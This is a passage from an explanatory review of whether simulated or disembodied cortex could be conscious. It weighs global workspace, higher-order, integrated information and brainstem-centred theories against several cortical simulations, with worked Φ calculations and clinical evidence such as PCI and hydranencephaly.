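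Gibbons and colleagues, who include supporters of both theories, reply that the theory predicts ignition at the end of a stimulus only if the person is aware of the ending. This defence is weak because people watching a single picture would probably notice it vanish, and the theory's supporters had accepted the prediction beforehand. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the picture appeared, so the electrodes were sensitive enough.

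A stronger reply is that Cogitate showed only visible pictures and did not compare seen with unseen ones, so it could not isolate the activity specific to consciousness. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* made that comparison using faint striped patterns, and found early prefrontal activity when people were aware of the pattern, in a design that reduced the influence of preparing a movement. This shows that the prefrontal cortex takes part in conscious perception at the threshold of visibility, but not that conscious perception requires it. Gibbons and colleagues plan to test this requirement more directly by using light to silence prefrontal areas in mice and measuring whether areas further back still represent the stimulus.

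The theory's predictions have also changed. For Cogitate, its supporters predicted a brief ignition, after which the brain would hold the information without sustained firing. The protocol by Gibbons and colleagues instead predicts that firing will maintain the information for as long as the animal is conscious of it. Anyone testing a simulated cortex would have to decide in advance which pattern would count as a sign of consciousness.

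Ferrante and colleagues note that theorists could respond to their results by changing the proposed anatomy and keeping the idea of a workspace. In that case, a whole-cortex simulation should not fail merely because its frontal areas contain little detail, provided that other areas broadcast the information. The somatosensory model would still fail wherever the workspace is located, because it has no processors outside touch.

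### Representing one's own states

In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version of higher-order theory, a person sees red consciously only if they also have a thought that they are seeing red. The sensory activity can occur without this thought, but then it is unconscious. Blindsight is the standard example. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can point to objects that they insist they don't see, so their brains process the objects. On this view, they lack the thought that they are seeing them.

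Other higher-order theories require something simpler than a thought. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau suggests that the brain constantly judges whether its sensory activity reflects the world, imagination or noise, and that a perception becomes conscious when the brain judges that it reliably reflects the world. In 2006 Lau and Richard Passingham found two conditions in which people identified shapes equally well but reported seeing them less often in one than in the other. Prefrontal activity varied with the reports, which suggests that it has more to do with awareness than with accuracy.

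Cogitate tests only some of these theories. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* explains that Cogitate's prefrontal results challenge versions in which the prefrontal cortex supplies visual content. They are less of a problem for versions in which the content stays in visual areas and the prefrontal cortex only makes it conscious.

A wiring diagram can't show whether a model has higher-order representations. In the somatosensory model, one touch area receives signals from another, but the receiving area may represent only the touch. A higher-order theory also requires a representation that the system is feeling the touch. No experiment on the detailed simulations has looked for such a representation.

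It is unclear whether rodents have higher-order representations. In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to choose between two odours and recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. Some cells fired according to how likely the choice was to be right, and the rats were more willing to wait for a reward when that likelihood was high. In 2014 Armin Lak and colleagues switched this area off. The rats chose as accurately as before, but the time they waited no longer matched their chances of being right. This looks like a brain monitoring its own decisions, and would probably meet Lau's requirement. It falls well short of a thought about oneself, because a circuit can calculate the odds of success without representing whose decision it was.

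These rats also had months of experience. Nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse's cortex, so the 2025 model uses wiring generated from general rules. It resembles a mouse's cortex statistically but contains nothing a particular mouse has learned. An animal may be born with some ability to monitor its own perceptions, but the model would lack any such ability learned through success and failure. Injected noise makes the problem worse, because a system of the kind Lau describes would have to tell noise from real sensory signals, and an untrained model has had no chance to learn the difference.

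The ideal cortical simulation is different because it copies every connection exactly. If the original animal used its cortex to represent its own states, the copy would contain the same mechanism.

### How the Butlin indicators would score the simulations

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) turned several theories of consciousness into a checklist for AI systems. They assume, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Of their 14 indicators, four come from workspace theory and four from higher-order theories. The list can also be applied to simulated cortex, though they did not design it for that.

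| Indicator | The 2025 mouse cortex | The ideal cortical simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised modules that work in parallel | Areas present, their functions untested | Yes |
| A workspace of limited capacity, with selective attention | Untested | Yes, if living cortex has one |
| Broadcast to all modules | Connections present, broadcast untested | Yes, among cortical modules |
| Using the workspace to consult modules in turn during a complex task | No task | Possible, as in silent planning |
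| Perception that is top-down, generative or noisy | Probably | Yes |
| Monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise | No evidence | Yes, if the copied cortex could do it |
| Beliefs that guide action and change with this monitoring | No evidence | Doubtful, since it cannot act |
| Sparse, smooth codes that place similar qualities close together | Untested | Yes |

The mouse cortex scores poorly mainly because the published material describes no experiments that would answer the questions. A language model's builders, by contrast, can give it tasks and watch how information moves through it. A low score here should leave an observer uncertain whether the system has the feature. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), which develops the method further, presents the indicators as a way to adjust one's degree of belief that a system is conscious, rather than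 as a yes-or-no test.

### Verdicts on the four test systems

| Test system | Global workspace theory | Higher-order theories |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 column | Ruled out: nothing to broadcast to | Ruled out: nothing monitors its sensory activity |
| The somatosensory model | Ruled out: it processes only touch | Ruled out on versions that need frontal areas; otherwise undetermined |
| The 2025 mouse cortex | Undetermined: it has the areas, but the published description covers only rest | Undetermined, but unlikely without learning |
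| The ideal cortical simulation | Counts, given suitable input and arousal | Counts if the copied cortex could represent its own states; otherwise ruled out |

Dehaene and Changeux don't claim that their 2005 network of 960 neurons is conscious, although it ignites. If ignition alone were enough for consciousness, the network would qualify before a simulated mouse cortex with 9 million neurons. Dehaene and Changeux call their network artificial and highly simplified, and say that a fuller model would broadcast the stimulus to many more processors. In the small network, the higher areas signal which of two stimuli occurred, but no other part of the network uses that information.

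The ideal cortical simulation avoids this objection because its visual, motor and memory areas would process the broadcast information as they do in an animal. It would still lack subcortical processors. *Recovery from disorders of consciousness*, which presents another simulation based on the theory, describes the broadcast as reaching both cortical and subcortical networks. If some of those subcortical networks are essential recipients, the ideal simulation's status would be undetermined. But the theory defines a workspace by how widely information is shared, and does not specify any single recipient as essential.

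## Integrated information theory and the computer that runs the model

Workspace and higher-order theories describe how a system must process information to be conscious, so a program that processed it that way could in principle qualify. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004, instead describes how a system's physical parts must affect one another. Under this theory, a living cortex could be conscious without a brainstem or body, but a perfect simulation of it on an ordinary computer could not.

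### From experience to physical requirements

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) take the existence of experience as certain, list five properties that they think every possible experience has, and infer a physical requirement from each. Most other theories start with the brain and look for whatever accompanies consciousness.

| Axiom | Claim about experience | Requirement for the physical system |
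|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for whoever has it | Its parts affect one another |
| Information | It is this experience and no other | Its current state picks out one specific past state and one specific future state |
| Integration | It is a whole | Its parts together have causes and effects that separate pieces would not have |
| Exclusion | It has definite borders | It consists of one definite set of parts, the most integrated one |
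| Composition | It has structure, such as a body lying on a bed | Smaller groups of its parts have causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

Cause-effect power is the ability to be affected and to have effects. To measure it, a researcher would put the system into each possible state and record how likely each next state is. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to physical requirements an inference to a good explanation, which is weaker than a proof. A critic could therefore agree that every experience is unified and still deny that experience requires this kind of physical unity.

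### Cutting the connections of a small network

A network of two units, A and B, is enough to show the calculation. Each unit is either on or off. At each step, A copies B's previous state without error, and B copies A's previous state with a 10% chance of error. If A is on and B is off, the next state will be A off and B on with a probability of 0.9.

The theory compares this probability with the average over all four possible starting states, which is 0.25. The power of the current state $s$ over a next state $\bar s$ is

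$$ii=p(\bar s\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(\bar s\mid s)}{p(\bar s)}=0.9\times\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.25}=1.66$$

The unit of measurement is the ibit, short for intrinsic bit. The logarithm increases the value when a system makes a state more likely than chance, and the factor in front reduces it when the system's influence is spread over several states.

To test for integration, the researcher cuts a connection by replacing its signal with random noise, which lowers the probability of the expected state to $p^\theta$. The loss is

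$$\varphi=p(\bar s\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(\bar s\mid s)}{p^\theta(\bar s\mid s)}$$

| Connection cut | Probability after the cut | Loss (ibits) | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B to A | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.25 | 1.66 | 0.83 |

The theory measures a system's integration at its weakest point, which is the cut with the smallest loss per connection. In this network, that cut severs the unreliable connection from A to B, so the system integrated information, $\varphi_s$, is 0.76 ibits. The full method repeats the calculation for the most likely previous state and keeps the lower result, but here the two results are equal.

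If there is no connection from B to A and A switches on and off at random, B still follows A. But a cut from B to A changes nothing, so $\varphi_s$ is zero. For the same reason, any network whose signals run only forwards scores zero, however large it is.

In a bigger network, many overlapping groups of units can have a positive $\varphi_s$, but only the group with the highest value counts in the theory, as a "complex". In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, one pair scores 0.17, all three units together score 0.13 and one unit alone scores 0.06. The pair is the complex, and the third unit is outside it even though it exchanges signals with the pair.

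A second measure, Φ (capital phi), gives the amount of consciousness. It is the sum of the integrated information of all distinctions and relations. A distinction is a group of units with its own cause and effect, and a relation is an overlap between causes or effects. In the two-unit network, each unit contributes a distinction worth 0.76. The cause and effect of each distinction overlap because they concern the same unit, which adds a relation worth 0.76 per distinction. Φ is therefore about 3.05. According to the theory, the pattern of distinctions and relations is what the experience is like.

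Taken literally, this implies that two copying units have a trace of experience. Supporters accept such results. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2015) accept that a light sensor joined to a memory element has a little experience, and they compare it to the little heat left in matter just above absolute zero.

### Why the cortex and not the cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons. People who lose nearly all of it walk unsteadily and slur their speech, but they do not report losing consciousness. This would be hard to explain if consciousness depended on the number of neurons or the amount of neural activity.

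Tononi and Koch attribute the difference between the cerebellum and the cortex to their wiring. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so cutting the connections between them would make little difference. The cortex consists of specialised cells that affect one another quickly and strongly. Published examples with six units each show how much wiring can affect Φ. Three weakly linked pairs form three separate complexes. A ring in which each unit copies the one before it forms a single complex with a Φ of only 7.65. A lattice of units with varied and overlapping connections has a Φ of 11,452.

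The same reasoning applies to generalised seizures and deep sleep. During a generalised seizure, neurons fire in synchrony, which leaves the cortex with few distinct states. In deep sleep, neurons repeatedly fall silent, which disrupts the effects that cortical areas have on one another.

These explanations fit the facts, but nobody has calculated Φ for a real cortex or cerebellum. The theory's supporters think the main complex lies towards the back of the cortex, because the wiring there looks like a lattice. They therefore predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw a picture, but the Cogitate study did not find this.

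### A living cortex on its own

Tononi and Koch consider the brainstem an enabling condition for consciousness, like the heart, which must pump blood to the brain but is not part of the experience. Their mathematics represents everything outside a complex as a fixed background condition. In their theory, a living cortex without a brainstem could be conscious if something else kept its chemistry in the waking range. Otherwise, its cells would probably fall into the slow alternation of deep sleep.

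Tononi and Koch leave open whether the main complex includes the thalamus. If it does, removing the thalamus would change the complex and might shrink it, but the remaining cortex would still contain a complex.

An isolated cortex would not need to perceive or do anything to be conscious, and it might not even need to fire much. Tononi and Koch predict that a cortex could be conscious while most of its pyramidal cells are nearly silent, as long as they can fire. Unlike a cell disabled by a drug, a silent cell that could have fired still makes some past and future states more likely than others. In a five-unit example, Φ is 22.26 when one unit is on, somewhat lower when it is off, and only 3.35 when it cannot turn on.

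Under global workspace theory, by contrast, a cortex that never ignites is not conscious of anything. Tononi and Koch suggest that some meditators approach the silent state when they report awareness without content. This is a weak test, because nobody has shown that these meditators' cortical cells are nearly silent.

### The same cortex as software

Tononi and Koch discuss detailed brain simulation, citing Markram's 2006 plan for Blue Brain. One of their illustrations shows a Blue Brain column beside an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer and a magnified slice of an Intel chip. Koch was then at the Allen Institute, which later helped build the 2025 mouse cortex simulation.

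Their first argument compares consciousness to mass. A star's mass bends the space around it, but a simulation of the star doesn't bend the space around the computer. Koch made the same point in a 2014 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, saying that a computer can simulate the weather but never gets wet. The analogy illustrates the theory but doesn't support it, because someone who thinks consciousness is more like arithmetic than like mass would expect a simulation of a brain to be conscious.

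Tononi and Koch's second argument is about the computer itself, which is as real as a brain and has its own cause-effect power. A researcher applying the theory would have to analyse the transistors, not the neurons they represent. Each transistor directly affects only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the machine would divide into many tiny complexes, each working at the speed of the computer's clock. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that this holds whatever software the machine runs.

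Koch's book *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019) develops the same view and concludes that no program could be conscious merely because it reproduces the brain in enough detail. A more accurate model changes the numbers in the computer's memory but not its circuits. Although the theory is mathematical, it doesn't treat consciousness as a calculation. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a review of the theory's strengths and weaknesses, points out that the algorithm for Φ is a tool for researchers and that the theory itself is non-computational.

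### A four-unit circuit and the computer that simulates it

In 2015 the claim about computers was only a suspicion. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, using a system small enough to analyse. They designed a simple computer of 117 units to simulate a target circuit of four on-off units called P, Q, R and S.

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, explain how the computer works:

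1. Four data registers hold the current state of the simulated circuit.
2. Program registers hold a table that gives the circuit's next state for each of its possible states.
3. A selector called a multiplexer uses the current state to find the right entry in the table.
4. Buffer units store the result until a clock lets the data registers change.

The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step of the circuit. Apart from this delay, its registers go through exactly the same states as the circuit, indefinitely.

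The two systems have very different causal structures. The four target units affect one another directly and form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a $\varphi_s$ of zero and breaks into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Its registers can influence one another only through the shared selector, and such bottlenecks keep the machine from forming a large complex.

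The team then replaced the target with another four-unit circuit that follows a different rule. The new target's causal structure was quite different from the old one's, but the computer needed only a new table to simulate it, and the computer's own causal structure hardly changed. Its small complexes therefore do not depend on what it simulates. If they have any experience, it would be much the same whether the program simulated a cortex or calculated a company's payroll.

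One objection is that the analysis of the computer is too fine-grained. Someone who checked only the four data registers, and only at every eighth update, would find that they follow the same table as P, Q, R and S. At that scale, the computer seems to have the target's causal structure.

The theory allows large units made of smaller ones, such as neurons made of molecules, but only if each large unit is integrated internally. Marshall and colleagues report that no permissible grouping of the computer's parts reproduces the target's structure. Much of the case against digital consciousness therefore depends on this rule for grouping parts. Supporters justify the rule by saying that an integrated whole cannot be built from parts that are not integrated themselves. No experiment has tested this principle about what exists.

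Marshall and colleagues argue that the same design could be extended to simulate any system without becoming more integrated. Findlay and colleagues are more cautious about brains and conclude that a computer could "possibly" simulate a person's neurons without reproducing the person's experience. The computers that run the cortical simulations are much more complicated than the 117-unit computer. Fugaku has a huge number of processors that work in parallel and exchange messages, and nobody has analysed such a machine. But each processor uses a clock and shared memory, and a synapse in the simulated mouse cortex is only a set of stored numbers, so the small example is a reasonable guide.

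### Chips with physical neurons

*What we are is more than what we do* accepts, however, that an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious if its causal structure were close enough to a natural brain's. Koch has said the same in his book and interviews. The parts of such a machine would have to affect one another as neurons do, so it would need physical connections instead of stored numbers.

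Neuromorphic chips, which copy some features of the brain's organisation, are a step in this direction. In the BrainScaleS system, electronic circuits physically imitate individual neurons, whereas SpiNNaker uses many small conventional processors that run neuron models as software. Even if each SpiNNaker processor handled only one neuron, it might not count as an integrated unit under the theory's grouping rule. Whether the Jülich circuit is conscious according to the theory could therefore depend on which chip runs it.

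Marshall and colleagues propose to model a neuromorphic computer, have it simulate a simple target, and compare the causal structures of the two. They think the computer might have little causal structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or a rich structure that matches the target's. In the second case it might be conscious, but its experience would have nothing to do with the simulated cells. The calculation will be harder than for the 117-unit computer, whose bottlenecks allowed shortcuts.

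| Test system | On an ordinary computer | As living tissue or hardware with the same physical connections |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 column | Ruled out | Counts, perhaps only minimally |
| The somatosensory model | Ruled out | Counts, with an unknown Φ |
| The 2025 mouse cortex | Ruled out | Counts, with an unknown Φ |
| The ideal cortical simulation | Ruled out | Counts, with nearly the experience of the original cortex |

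"Ruled out" here means that, under integrated information theory, the simulated cortex would not be conscious, though small circuits in the computer might have a trace of experience. A living cortical column would count as conscious because its cells affect one another in loops and the theory, unlike the workspace theory, sets no minimum size.

### Stimulating the cortex and compressing the response

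Φ is out of reach for a human brain, but the theory has inspired a clinical test. If consciousness requires a brain to be both integrated and rich in possible states, then a disturbance at one point should spread widely and affect different places differently. In 2013 Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues turned this idea into the perturbational complexity index, or PCI:

1. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse to the cortex, many times over, while electrodes on the scalp record the response.
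2. Software estimates the activity at many points on the cortex over about the next third of a second. It writes a 1 wherever and whenever the response clearly exceeds the activity before the pulse, and a 0 everywhere else.
3. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts the distinct patterns in this table.

The index is

$$\text{PCI}=\frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H}$$

where $c$ is the number of patterns, $L$ is the number of entries in the table, and $H$ is the entropy of the mixture of ones and zeros, which corrects for how much of the cortex responded. A response that stays in one place compresses well and scores low. So does one that spreads everywhere but looks the same everywhere. A response that is both widespread and varied scores high.

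In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set a cut-off of 0.31 for the index, using 150 people who they could be confident were either conscious or unconscious. Every conscious person's highest score was above the cut-off, and every unconscious person's was below it. The conscious group included dreamers and people under ketamine, who do not respond but often describe vivid experiences afterwards, so the index measures more than wakefulness or the ability to respond.

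The perfect separation is less impressive because the cut-off of 0.31 came from the same people, but the index also did well on new cases. It was above the cut-off in 36 of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness. It was also above it in 9 of 43 patients who were awake but showed no such signs. These nine may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them.

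Mattia D'Andola and colleagues (2018) also adapted the test to isolated cortex by electrically stimulating slices of ferret cortex, which by default alternate between activity and silence. Drugs that reduced this alternation made the responses more complex. A slice's score can't be compared with the human cut-off, because the slice is tiny and the electrodes sit directly on it. But the experiment shows that the complexity of the response can change in cortex with no brainstem attached.

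Researchers can also compute a score for a computer model. In 2019 Siouar Bensaid and colleagues simulated human brain waves with a model of cell populations in the cortex and thalamus. By changing the strength of the connections between thalamus and cortex, they reproduced the difference in complexity between healthy volunteers and patients with disorders of consciousness. No one appears to have published a score for any of the detailed cortical simulations.

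The 2015 column would probably score low in both of its main states, because its bursts are too uniform and its asynchronous responses are too local. The somatosensory model and the mouse cortex are more likely to score high because they have long-range connections.

Under this theory, even a very high score would not mean that a simulation is conscious. In a person, the pulse disturbs the same physical parts that might form a complex, so the response is indirect evidence about their causal structure. In a simulation, the modeller changes some stored voltages, and the program calculates how the tissue would have responded. An accurate model of a conscious cortex has to score high, so a high score would be evidence that the model is accurate. A researcher would have to disturb the computer's transistors to learn about the computer's own causal structure.

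### Objections and replies

The success of PCI is the best evidence for integrated information theory, but it mainly supports the general idea that consciousness requires both integration and variety. Michael Cerullo raised a related objection in *The Problem with Phi* (2015). He invented a deliberately trivial theory and argued that it explained the known facts about the brain as well as integrated information theory does. He also argued that Tononi had not justified the principle that links information to consciousness.

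Marshall and colleagues answer that their theory predicted the importance of this balance before anyone had measured it, whereas other theories accommodated it later. That is an advantage over a theory invented after the measurements. But their theory's conclusion about simulated cortex depends on the exact definition of Φ, the rule for grouping parts, and the claim that hardware matters, and the prediction doesn't depend on any of these.

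Other critics think the theory attributes consciousness to the wrong things. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, objects that it implies a simple two-dimensional grid of logic gates is conscious, although a single line of them is not. Tononi accepts this implication. Aaronson admires his consistency but thinks such a strange result should make people re-examine their reasons for believing the theory. Intuitions about grids are unreliable, so the example doesn't refute the theory. It does show that the theory covers systems very different from the brains on which researchers have tested it, and a computer is almost as different from those brains as a grid is.

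*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticises the claim that a simulated brain would not be conscious, using a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are gradually replaced with digital substitutes. If the substitutes work perfectly, the person's behaviour never changes. But if integrated information theory is right and the substitutes are ordinary digital processors, the person's consciousness must shrink or vanish at some point, even as the person sincerely reports that nothing has changed. Cerullo uses a similar argument.

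Supporters can accept this, since Tononi and Koch already predict that if the fibres between the two halves of the brain weakened gradually, one mind would at some point suddenly become two. But they also have to accept that a person's reports could become completely wrong without any change in how the person thinks or acts, which is a serious problem for a theory whose evidence comes largely from what people report.

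In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this dependence on reports into a general objection called the unfolding argument. Engineers can convert a network with loops into a purely forward one by adding a new copy of its units for each step in time. Over a limited period, the unfolded network gives the same output as the original for every input, including reports about what it sees, but its Φ is zero. An experiment that relies on reports would therefore give the same results for both networks. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false, if the unfolded network is conscious, or impossible to test. Their argument also applies to Lamme's recurrent processing theory, according to which purely forward networks also lack experience.

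The usual reply is that researchers start with familiar brains before turning to unknown machines. Tononi and Koch propose to test the theory first on their own consciousness, then on other healthy people and on monkeys, and only then to extend it to harder cases. All human brains have loops, so no unfolded brain would confuse the results, and experimenters can alter the connections and see what changes.

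This reply works for research on people but is much less helpful for simulations. A perfect simulation of a person's brain would give the same reports as the person, but under the theory, those reports would not count as evidence of consciousness. No further experiment on the simulation could show whether that is correct. The theory's conclusion about the simulation can be only as strong as the evidence from human brains, which has not yet separated physical causal structure from the functions that go with it.

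The theory is also hard to apply in practice. If each of the 31,000 neurons in the 2015 column were either on or off, the column would have about $10^{9{,}332}$ possible states, and almost as many groups of neurons could be the complex, far too many for any computer to check. Marshall and colleagues hope to estimate $\varphi_s$ by sampling states and cuts and reporting a margin of error. They acknowledge that researchers have not systematically checked the existing shortcuts against exact values.

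This means that no one can yet use the theory to calculate how much consciousness a living column would have. An exact calculation is even less feasible for the simulated column, because the relevant parts are the computer's transistors, which far outnumber the neurons. The case against the simulation being conscious rests on the general design of digital computers, so a proof that this design always prevents a large complex would be more useful than a value of Φ for any one machine.

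## The brainstem: arousal and feeling

Most theorists who locate consciousness in the cortex think that the brainstem switches the cortex on, so a suitable artificial drive might replace it. Tononi and Koch's comparison of the brainstem to the heart is one version of this arousal claim. A smaller group of neuroscientists defends a feeling claim, that the upper brainstem and neighbouring structures generate the most basic experiences, such as pain, hunger and fear, and that the cortex adds detail to them. If they are right, a cortex with nothing attached would have no experiences to add detail to, however carefully modellers stimulated it.

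### Two meanings of "enabling"

In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun found that stimulating certain groups of brainstem cells activated an animal's whole cortex. Damage to the same places could make animals drowsy or comatose. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms writes in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019) that the smallest brainstem injuries that cause coma in people lie in or near the parabrachial nuclei. Neuroscientists accommodated these findings by dividing consciousness into a level, which the brainstem sets, and contents, which the cortex supplies. Koch therefore calls the deep brainstem nuclei "enablers". Solms thinks this division rescued an old theory that the evidence had undermined.

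Bayne, Seth and Massimini point out in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020) that calling the brainstem an enabler of consciousness leaves open whether it is replaceable or part of the physical basis of consciousness. If it contributes to consciousness as lightning does to a forest fire, which a cigarette could also start, electrical or chemical stimulation might work in its place.

Bayne and his co-authors also consider a mixed view, on which the brainstem's activating systems are replaceable but the higher-order nuclei of the thalamus are not. The ideal cortical simulation would still not be conscious on this view, because it has no thalamus.

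### Theories that start from feeling

The claim about feeling goes back to the neurosurgeons Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who removed large pieces of cortex from epileptic patients under local anaesthetic and talked with them throughout. In a 1954 book based on 750 operations, they reported that these removals never interrupted consciousness, and that stimulating the cortex never produced the full electrical pattern of an absence seizure, in which a person briefly loses consciousness while remaining upright. They concluded that a system in the upper brainstem integrates the activity of the cortex and is central to consciousness. The operations are limited evidence for this because every patient kept a good deal of cortex. They show that consciousness can survive the loss of many different parts of the cortex, but it may still need some.

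Bjorn Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, updated the proposal and argued that the system helps an animal decide what to do next. The best choice depends on what the animal needs, what is around it and what its body can do from its present position, and each of these affects the others. A thirsty animal may do better to approach a nearby puddle than a distant stream, unless a predator is beside the puddle.

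Merker proposes that the brain combines sensory information, motives and possible actions in the roof of the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. The superior colliculus, part of this roof, contains layered maps of what the animal sees, hears and touches. The hypothalamus and the periaqueductal gray, a region just beneath the colliculus, supply motives. The basal ganglia supply information about possible actions. Together these form a model of a body inside a world, organised around a single point of view and shaped by feelings. In Merker's theory, this arrangement makes an animal conscious.

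Breathing, for example, is automatic and usually unconscious, but a person whose blood gases go far out of range feels a panicky need for air. Merker argues that this happens because the problem now calls for action on the surroundings, such as clearing the airway, so it has to compete with other needs and opportunities.

The cortex evolved later and feeds into this older system. Since no motor nerve starts above the midbrain, all the cortex's influence on behaviour must pass through a narrow neck of tissue. Merker suggests that cortical activity enters awareness when it crosses a threshold into the midbrain system, and that layer 5 pyramidal cells, the only cortical cells that project to the colliculus, carry it there. He cites a brain-imaging study in which the colliculus was active when people experienced an illusion but not when the same stimuli did not produce it. The result fits his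 prediction, although it does not show that the colliculus caused the awareness. In a cortex-only system, layer 5 cells would have no midbrain to project to, so no activity could cross the threshold.

Jaak Panksepp reached a similar conclusion by studying emotion. He held that circuits in the brainstem and the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion, generate feelings such as fear, rage and the urge to play, each with its own chemical signals. Electrical stimulation of these circuits produces strong emotional reactions, and human patients can describe the feelings. This implies that a cortex alone could represent a threat without being afraid of it.

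Antonio Damasio argued that to have a feeling is to register the state of one's body as better or worse. A feeling is pleasant if the body's prospects are improving and unpleasant if they are getting worse. He later adopted Panksepp's view that the brainstem generates feelings. An isolated cortex has no bodily states to register, so it would lack what Damasio considers the basis for the rest of consciousness.

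Solms combines these ideas into a theory of felt needs. A need has a settling point, such as a normal body temperature. Moving away from it feels bad and returning to it feels good. A thermostat also corrects deviations, but Solms does not think thermostats feel anything. He thinks feeling is useful to an organism that has several kinds of need, cannot attend to them all at once and faces a situation for which it has no ready response. The organism has to rank its needs, try something and feel whether the attempt is working. In his view, the cortex stores memories and makes experience more stable and detailed, but its processing is not conscious in itself.

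His main argument for starting with feeling is that perception and learning can happen unconsciously, whereas an unfelt feeling is a contradiction. This is true, but partly because of what "feeling" means. If a brainstem circuit made an animal freeze or cry out without any experience, people would not call its activity a feeling. The argument therefore cannot show which circuits are conscious.

Solms does not object to artificial consciousness as such. Closer To Truth's *Solms's Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness* describes building a conscious artificial system as the decisive test of his theory. Solms thinks that the cortical simulations lack needs and that adding more cortex would not help.

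### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a stroke in the womb or some other early injury destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem usually survives. Doctors have routinely classified these children as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. But in 1999 Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four of them and judged them all conscious by the usual neurological criteria.

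Merker joined an internet group for the children's families, read more than 26,000 messages and spent a week with five of the children. They smiled, laughed, cried and responded differently to familiar people than to strangers. Some preferred particular toys or tunes, and some had learned to set off a toy with a switch. They also had absence seizures, and their parents could tell when a seizure had ended and the child was "back".

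Most of these children keep some scraps of cortex, which could in principle explain their behaviour. Merker argues against this because their hearing is usually better than their sight, even though the surviving cortex is more often visual than auditory. This is a good reason to credit the brainstem with their responses to sound, but the remaining cortex may still contribute to other behaviour. The evidence also comes more from parents' reports and informal observation than from controlled tests.

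Experiments on animals avoid some of these problems. Rats whose cortex has been removed can groom, swim, play and mate, and a casual observer might not notice anything wrong with them. Rats operated on soon after birth can later raise pups. A brain without a cortex can therefore produce organised, motivated behaviour, but whether that behaviour involves feeling is a separate question.

### The reply from cortical theorists

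Two replies to Merker appeared alongside his article. Anton Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but attributes experience to the cortex and thalamus. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) argues that the behaviour of these children and rats does not seem to require reflective consciousness. Merker could accept this, since he claims only that they have simple experiences. Coenen's objection is more serious because it concerns experience of any kind.

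People can do complicated things unconsciously, as in blindsight. Some people keep talking during an absence seizure and remember nothing afterwards. When hydranencephalic children smile at a familiar voice, that might be unconscious too, and they cannot say whether it is. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposes looking for a difference in these children between non-REM sleep and REM sleep, when vivid dreams occur. But the brainstem generates REM sleep, so the difference could appear even in a child who never experiences anything.

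Cortical theorists can also point out that damage to the cortex removes specific contents of experience. A person who loses the primary visual cortex stops seeing but can still hear and feel pain. Stimulating the cortex directly can also produce sights, sounds and touches without any signal from the sense organs. These findings are strong evidence that the cortex shapes what people experience, which is compatible with the feeling claim. They would count against the claim only if cortical damage could also abolish basic feeling while leaving the brainstem healthy.

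Adults with massive damage to both sides of the cortex usually end up in a vegetative state. Merker replies that such damage also disrupts the brainstem, which normally receives a great deal of input from the cortex. He cites an experiment by James Sprague, who removed the visual areas from one side of a cat's brain. The cat ignored everything on the opposite side of space until Sprague also removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side of the brain. It could then turn towards moving objects again, so some of the apparent blindness had come from an imbalance in the midbrain. However, cats treated this way do not regain the ability to tell patterns apart, so the midbrain could not take over everything the cortex had done.

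Solms also argues from what he calls a double dissociation. He says that brainstem damage can abolish consciousness in a person with an intact cortex, but removing the cortex does not abolish it. This is a one-way dependence, whereas a double dissociation would require two functions, each of which survives the loss of the other. The argument also still relies on behaviour as evidence that children and animals without a cortex are conscious.

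Even if the children do have feelings, this would show only that a brainstem can support experience without much cortex, not that a cortex needs a brainstem to be conscious. A cortex might also support experience of its own if something kept it active. Coma is the best evidence against this, but the arousal claim explains coma equally well.

### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by hemispherotomy, in which they cut the connections between a diseased hemisphere and the rest of the brain but leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply. The other hemisphere keeps the patient conscious. Bayne, Seth and Massimini asked whether the disconnected one might also be conscious. If so, it would be what they call an island of awareness, a stream of experience that no sensory input shapes and no movement can express. They raised the same question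 about brain tissue grown in a dish and about pig brains that researchers had kept partly working outside the body.

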